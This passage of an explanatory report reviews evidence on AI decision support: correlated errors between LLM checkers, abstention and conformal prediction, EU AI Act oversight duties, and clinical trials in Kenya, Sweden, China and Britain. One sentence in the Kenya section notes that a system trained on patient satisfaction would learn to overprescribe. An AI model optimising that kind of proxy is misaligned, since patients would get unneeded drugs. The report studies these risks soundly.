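Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims pass both models. With a correlation of 0.36, about 10% pass both.

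Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. In tests that read the internal activity of 15 open-weight models, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activity. Much of the overlap comes from each model's own error rate, so choosing a more accurate checker can help more than choosing a less closely related one.

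A developer can detect some shared errors without an answer key, for example by asking two models whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share an error. The check finds nothing if both models say that 61 is larger and not smaller, because those answers are wrong but consistent.

Commercial models also make similar mistakes to one another. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, the same three families as in the traffic light, had an average correlation of 0.77. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked at 15 difficult science questions that both GPT-4.1 and a small Claude model got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as many as expected by chance, and usually chose it consistently. *Correlated Errors in Large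 Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models were more alike, so better models may not solve this problem.

A majority vote has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one. In medicine, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven current systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on real patients' cases. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems picked the same wrong option. Doctors had chosen these cases because they expected AI to get them wrong, so the result does not show how often this would happen with ordinary patients.

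If all three models behind the traffic light made the same error, the light would be orange or green beside a wrong diagnosis. Judging by the income experiment, the physician would then be more likely to accept the diagnosis than without the light.

When errors are rare, a larger share of warnings are false alarms. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in records of AI agents' work with patient files and asked six open-weight models to find them. If 5% of records contained an error, 63% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct, and at 1% only 25% would be. By the same arithmetic, about 97% would be correct if half the records contained an error, as half the recommendations did in the physicians' trial. Doctors who see mostly false alarms may learn to ignore warnings, and a session of six cases is too short to show whether they do.

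### Deciding before seeing the advice

A person who has already reached a diagnosis has something to compare with the advice. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial of this idea. One group of physicians used an AI system from the start. Another worked alone with conventional resources, then gave the system the case and their own answers, read its second opinion, and kept or revised their answers. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both groups did better than physicians with only conventional resources, but working with the AI was not automatically better than the AI alone. The trial therefore supports using AI in either order more clearly than it supports deciding first.

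Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice does not prevent automation bias. Everyone in the puzzle experiment answered first, and many still switched to wrong suggestions that came with high confidence. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study also made their own estimates first. When the AI's advice moved an estimate across an important 25% threshold, the change was for the better in 29 cases and for the worse in 38. Deciding first can also make people stick to a mistake, as doctors did in most of Campagner and colleagues' datasets.

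A language model that sees the physician's answer before giving its own may also lean towards it, so its second opinion is independent only if the physician withholds that answer until the model has replied.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice also loses much of the time that AI could save, because the doctor has to work through the whole case and then read the advice. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on interfaces and reports that questions or feedback meant to make users reflect often lowered performance and trust, because they demanded more effort. It may make sense to have people decide first only when a mistake would be serious and they know enough to form a useful first opinion.

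### Accuracy against coverage

Abstention means the system declines to answer, or refers the case to a person, when it is too uncertain. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 cases right, and its developer lets it answer only the cases where it is most confident.

| Cases answered | Wrong answers given | Error rate among answers | Cases left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
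| 100 | 20 | 20% | 0 |
| 90 | 12 | 13% | 10 |
| 70 | 6 | 9% | 30 |
| 40 | 2 | 5% | 60 |

The error rate falls because this system tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. If confidence had no relation to accuracy, the error rate would stay at about 20% no matter how many cases the system declined. The people who take over the declined cases get the harder ones, so their error rate will probably rise.

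### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets a developer set the confidence threshold with a mathematical guarantee instead of by trial and error. In its basic form, the system gives a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. For example, if every patient has exactly one of three illnesses, the developer could have the list include the true illness 80% of the time.

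1. The developer sets aside calibration cases, patients with known diagnoses whom the model did not train on. Nine are enough for an example.
2. Each case gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true illness. A high score means that the model did badly. In order, the nine scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.85.
3. The developer multiplies the number of cases plus one by the chosen rate, rounding up if necessary. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.60.
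4. For a new patient, the system lists every illness that would score 0.60 or less, which means every illness with a probability of at least 40%.

| New patient | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Chronic lung disease | Illnesses listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 15% | 10% | Pneumonia |
| B | 48% | 42% | 10% | Pneumonia, heart failure |
| C | 38% | 35% | 27% | None |

The system can answer for patient A and refer B and C to a doctor. The guarantee holds because a new patient from the same population is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten scores. The patient therefore has at least an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. A poor model produces longer or less useful lists.

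The 80% is an average over all patients, so the rate can be lower among those for whom the system gives a single answer. If 60 of 100 patients get one diagnosis and 40 get a longer list, all 20 permitted misses could fall among the 60, and a third of the single answers would be wrong.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) uses a related method that limits the error rate among the answers given. It tries several thresholds on calibration questions and keeps the one that lets the system answer the most questions while the evidence still shows that the error rate is below a limit. The error rate on the calibration questions must be below that limit by some margin. For example, if the system answers 100 calibration questions at a single threshold, it can make at most eight errors for the test to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 15%.

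The researchers applied the method to a medical system that asks one small model the same question eight times. On a set of exam questions, all eight first answers agreed 746 times, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. Because agreement could not identify these errors, the researchers also checked whether the eight explanations supported one another and whether the answer survived a search for opposing evidence. With a 15% limit on the error rate, the system answered about 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. Answering all 746 would also have kept the error rate under 15%, so the system left almost half of them unanswered partly to obtain the proof.

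Both guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Suppose a hospital with sicker patients uses the nine-patient threshold, and 40% of true illnesses there score above 0.60. The list will contain the true illness only 60% of the time, instead of the guaranteed 80%. If a patient has an illness that is not among the three, the system may confidently list one wrong diagnosis instead of abstaining. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers in Wang and colleagues' study were wrong, so a threshold from the easier exam would offer no protection there. Recalibrating on recent local cases can restore the guarantee, but the hospital needs their true outcomes, which it often has only for the patients it chose to test.

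### A clinical test of abstention

Developers usually estimate the benefit of abstention by assuming that when the AI abstains, doctors will decide as they would have without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine American states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. A patient could have several of these or none.

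Everyone began with three cases without AI. In the next six, one group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld its wrong predictions and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the conditions for which the system made a prediction it would withhold from the second group. Almost all of these predictions were wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | System abstained |
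|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Abstention removed the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. When the system showed no prediction for pneumonia, clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean that. They may also have focused on the conditions for which the system did show a prediction. In respiratory failure, a missed treatment can be more dangerous than an unnecessary one.

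Overall accuracy was 55%, not significantly different from the 62% without AI, but missed treatments rose significantly. The abstention was also nearly ideal, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, whereas a real system would let some through. Missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision support before, compared with 13 points among the others. Practice might therefore help, although the experienced group also differed in age and profession.

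### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act treats some decision support as high-risk, including systems that help officials assess benefit claims or help judges apply the law. Article 10 requires the data for training and testing these systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. That last requirement addresses some distribution shift, but not changes that happen after training.

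Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of possible automation bias, a term used in the Act. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not yet apply. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The 2027 date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as benefits and justice. The 2028 date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which included medical devices in the original Act.

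The experiments give little reason to expect that awareness will be enough. In Qazi's first trial, planted errors still misled physicians who had taken a course on evaluating AI output critically. The authority to overrule a system is also of limited use to people who can't tell when it is wrong, and most radiologists in the mammography experiment couldn't. Warnings about particular cases helped trained physicians in the second trial, and Article 14 allows systems to give such warnings.

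The Act sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that an overseer must catch. A benefits office could train its staff, give them the power to reject any recommendation and still not know how many errors they would notice. To find out, it would have to plant errors in some recommendations and count how many the staff caught.

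## What trials with patients, clinicians and the public show

An official who catches most planted errors may still leave claimants no better off. Researchers have to follow real decisions to their results to find out whether advice helps anyone. They can measure how experts rate the decisions, what users do with the advice, whether people's health improves and how much work the system saves or adds. A system can improve one of these without changing the others.

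### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice. Penda and its records supplier built AI Consult, which sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit. Each time the officer finishes a section, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or medicines, the model checks the record so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow marks a comment the officer may open, and red opens a pop-up the officer has to acknowledge. The officer still makes the decision.

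*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half the officers in each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians graded the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had it. The table covers the main study period, March and April 2025. The error rates are approximate, worked out from the reductions the paper reports.

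| Type of error | Visits without AI Consult | Visits with AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). Random disagreement is more likely to hide a difference between two groups than to create one, so it does not undermine the result, but a bias shared by the physicians could. They saw only the written record, and AI Consult led officers to write more, about 600 characters per note by the end compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care, especially for history-taking. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

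Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, and fewer than four in ten answered. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to quality, because those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% compared with 12.3%). They were presumably satisfied to leave with a prescription, so a system trained on their satisfaction would learn to overprescribe.

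The tool added work, too. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without.

At first, officers with the tool ignored many of its alerts, and 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda could count alerts for the officers without access because the software ran silently during their visits. Penda then made the software faster, coached the officers and told each one how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors rose from 4% in the first month, which may have been due to chance, to 13%.

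A review of 12 safety reports found no case in which the model's advice caused harm. One report concerned an infant who died after a visit in the AI group. The model had recommended oxygen, but the software was not yet displaying red alerts reliably, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them.

### The randomised trial at the same clinics

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), made patients' health the main outcome. It randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and six Kenyan family physicians judged the outcomes. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but took no part in the design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

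The physicians counted a case as a treatment failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). But after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

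The direction probably reversed because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group but 9% of the other group. The estimate favoured the tool within 14 of the 16 clinics. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but anything from 13 fewer to one more is plausible.

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which would have been a remarkable effect for a pop-up. The result makes a benefit that large unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. According to simulations run after the first results, detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Michigan Public (2026) reported that an officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with prompting the referral that confirmed a heart defect.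 A few cases like this would barely change the average, though they would matter greatly to the families.

Experts again preferred the records of officers who had the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool, for both diagnosis and treatment plan. But the trial found no improvement in several specific decisions, including antibiotics for fever, malaria medicines and the diagnosis of high blood pressure. These decisions depend less on how well an officer writes, so the result gives some support to the suspicion that the ratings partly reward good notes. The groups were small, though, with 315 feverish patients in the antibiotic comparison. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports the favourable ratings in its headline, and quotes a warning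 that the findings may not apply in richer countries, where care is already better.

Officers often did not follow good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28%. This trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason the tool's effect on health was too small to detect.

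The model cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, without the extra time seen in the earlier study.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) has the most favourable results of any large trial discussed here. It randomised 105,934 women in Sweden's national screening programme between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara software first gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, one radiologist then read mammograms with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. Researchers at Lund University led the trial, with funding from the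 Swedish Cancer Society, the regional cancer centres and the government.

Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and Sánchez reports that the number of readings fell by 44%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, which concern cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard-reading group.

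The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if its rate of interval cancers was at most 20% higher than the standard method's. Its rate was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The method passed because the top of the interval is below 1.20, but the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that the AI method's rate was lower. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces fewer missed cancers. The count was lower (82 compared with 93), but the difference could be due to chance.

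Screening with AI also had higher sensitivity (80.5% compared with 73.8%) and the same specificity (98.5%). Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. With AI, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80%. If the interval cancers had not changed, it would still have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%, so most of the gain comes from the additional cancers found at screening.

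In MASAI, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard screening, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards, so the benefit of finding the additional cancers is unclear. Some of the others would have been found at a later screening round, and finding them early may save lives. Some may never have caused symptoms, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis.

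Even so, this is strong evidence that the software let radiologists do much less reading without missing more cancers. Results depend on how the AI is used. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another Swedish trial in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists and detection stayed about the same, and a Korean study in which it assisted a single reader and detection rose by 14%. The review averages the three results but advises readers not to use the average, because the trials addressed different questions. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* similarly attributes the gains to the particular tool and its place in the screening process.

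### A chatbot before the specialist visit

Many patients in China see a hospital specialist without a referral. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes PreA, a chatbot that interviews these patients and writes a report for the specialist, with possible diagnoses and tests. A mainly academic team that included researchers from the technology company Tencent both built PreA, using a small OpenAI model, and tested it. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. A third of the patients used PreA alone, a third used it with a helper and a third did not use it, and having a helper made no measurable difference.

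| Average time per patient, in minutes | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Patient talks to the chatbot | 3.5 | 0 |
| Specialist reads the report | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Consultation | 3.1 | 4.4 |

PreA shortened consultations by 29%. Patients spent more time in total, but they would probably have spent the extra minutes in a waiting room anyway. They found communication easier with PreA (3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44), although they knew which group they were in. Specialists rated PreA's reports far more helpful than the usual ones, which is unsurprising because the usual ones gave only the patient's age and sex.

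The researchers also looked for automation bias. They trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of doctors who had seen a PreA report from the notes of those who had not, and it did no better than chance. The two groups' numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly either. This is partly because doctors read the report on the patient's phone, which was meant to prevent copying. Doctors could still have adopted the chatbot's opinion and written it in their own words, but a large effect of that kind should have changed the notes.

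The same finding limits the case for PreA. About 65% of the specialists called it useful for their decisions, but the notes show no sign that their decisions changed. The trial did not measure patients' health, so the evidence is limited to time and communication.

### Members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested people who lack clinicians' ability to recognise much of a model's output. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each up to two of ten invented medical scenarios to treat as their own. Participants had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

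Three groups each used a different language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever sources they normally would, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
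| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant then named one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing the level of care and better at naming relevant conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, a little under half of the control group did.

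Information was lost both from participant to model and from model to participant. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out details the model needed, and more symptoms came out later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. Even when the model had mentioned a relevant condition, many participants did not include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were relevant, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

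The models made mistakes of their own. When two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended an Australian emergency number to someone in Britain.

Ordinary tests would not have predicted this. On exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where the people using them scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but it did badly on different scenarios than people did. A developer who tests a medical chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore fix the wrong problems.

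The participants were not ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully or panic and describe it less well. The comparison with the models alone is also slightly unfair to people, because the models received a complete account written by doctors. But patients do leave things out, and a doctor's questions are meant to make up for it. The conversations date from August to October 2024, so the models are old. Newer ones may ask better questions, though Bean and colleagues were unsure whether higher scores on medical tests would carry over to real users.

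### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Trials usually compare people using a system with people working without it. If using the system weakens people's own skills, this comparison misses the harm that appears when the software fails. A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues looked for such a loss of skill in colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the study, which was funded by the European Commission and the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science. Four centres introduced a system made by Olympus in late 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after.

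The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One possible explanation is that doctors move their eyes less across the screen when the AI is on, as a separate study found.

Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, has several objections to the study. It was observational, so the patients before and after may have differed in ways nobody recorded. It is unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to an examination without AI. The paper does not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which strongly affects how much they find. The study included only 19 doctors, too few to examine each one's results separately.

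The later group contained more men, who have more adenomas, so this difference alone should have raised detection. Instead, after adjustment for this and other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. However, the number of advanced adenomas per examination was almost unchanged (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. The study is a good reason to run a randomised test of whether doctors lose skill, but it is too weak to establish that AI caused the decline.

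If the decline is real, it also affects how to interpret other trials. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of this gap could come from doctors who had grown used to AI and did worse without it. Zhou thinks this explanation is hard to support without checking which doctors did the unassisted examinations in each trial.

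### What the more successful systems had in common

AI Consult, Transpara and PreA all obtained the facts without relying on the user to know which ones mattered. AI Consult read the clinical record, Transpara read the image and PreA interviewed the patient. Participants in Bean's study, by contrast, had to decide what to type. The three systems also gave their advice unprompted. An earlier version of AI Consult waited for officers to press a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

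Adapting the tools to local conditions took a lot of work. Penda put Kenyan guidelines, local disease patterns and details of its clinics into the model's instructions. Early versions raised red alerts over missing patient history that officers had never routinely recorded, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It added the green tick because officers were waiting to see whether an alert would come. Some officers still complained that the model recommended drugs they did not have. PreA's developers had more than 200 patients, health workers, nurses and doctors from 11 provinces try to make it fail, and then limited its interviews to about eight to ten exchanges.

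Even at the end of the 2025 study of AI Consult, about 35% of visits in the AI group began with a red alert, although developers often promise alerts only when needed. The alerts were informative about diagnosis, as physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended on red and 21% of those that ended on green. The colour was unrelated to the physicians' judgement of the choice of tests.

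AI decision support probably also works better on narrow tasks. Sánchez concludes that AI has improved clinicians' work in bounded detection tasks, such as reading mammograms, but not in open-ended diagnosis. The Kenyan results are somewhere in between, since ratings improved across all of primary care but there was no clear gain in health.

All of this is inferred from a few examples, since no trial varied these features one at a time. Penda's own evidence that coaching worked is a comparison of one month with the next, but Penda also changed the software's speed and instructions during that time.

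These trials are also all medical. The closest legal evidence, the randomised trial of law students with a retrieval tool, used set exercises and no clients. A clinic can phone its patients after two weeks, but a benefits office that wrongly refuses a claim may never hear from the claimant again. Medical results are therefore a weak basis for predicting the effects of similar advice in a benefits office.

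### Whether better data made the difference

None of the randomised trials isolates the effect of data quality or human feedback, because each compares people who had a system with people who did not. AI Consult used a general model with written instructions and a few examples, and Penda did not train it further. AI Consult's results show what such a model can do after its maker's usual curation and RLHF, but not how much either contributed.

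The closest thing to a test is an experiment PreA's developers ran before their trial. They recorded 515 real consultations in rural clinics and community health centres, corrected the transcripts and fine-tuned a copy of the chatbot on them. Both versions then interviewed 300 simulated patients, and experts rated the reports without knowing which version wrote them.

| Average rating, out of 5 | Original PreA | Fine-tuned on real consultations |
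|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Choice of tests | 4.23 | 2.21 |

The version fine-tuned on transcripts from hurried clinics reproduced the doctors' habits. It gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases, failed to suggest needed tests in 39%, and copied the doctors' brusque tone. The transcripts accurately recorded what the doctors said, so checking them for transcription errors could not have removed the problem.

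This is good evidence that authentic local data can make a model worse. It is weaker evidence about curation, because the developers did not try a third version trained only on the best consultations. The fine-tuning also overrode some of PreA's original instructions, and the experts had helped to refine the original version by the same standards they used to judge it. To measure what curation contributes in real care, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians to one of two versions of a system that differed only in their training data or ratings, then follow the patients.
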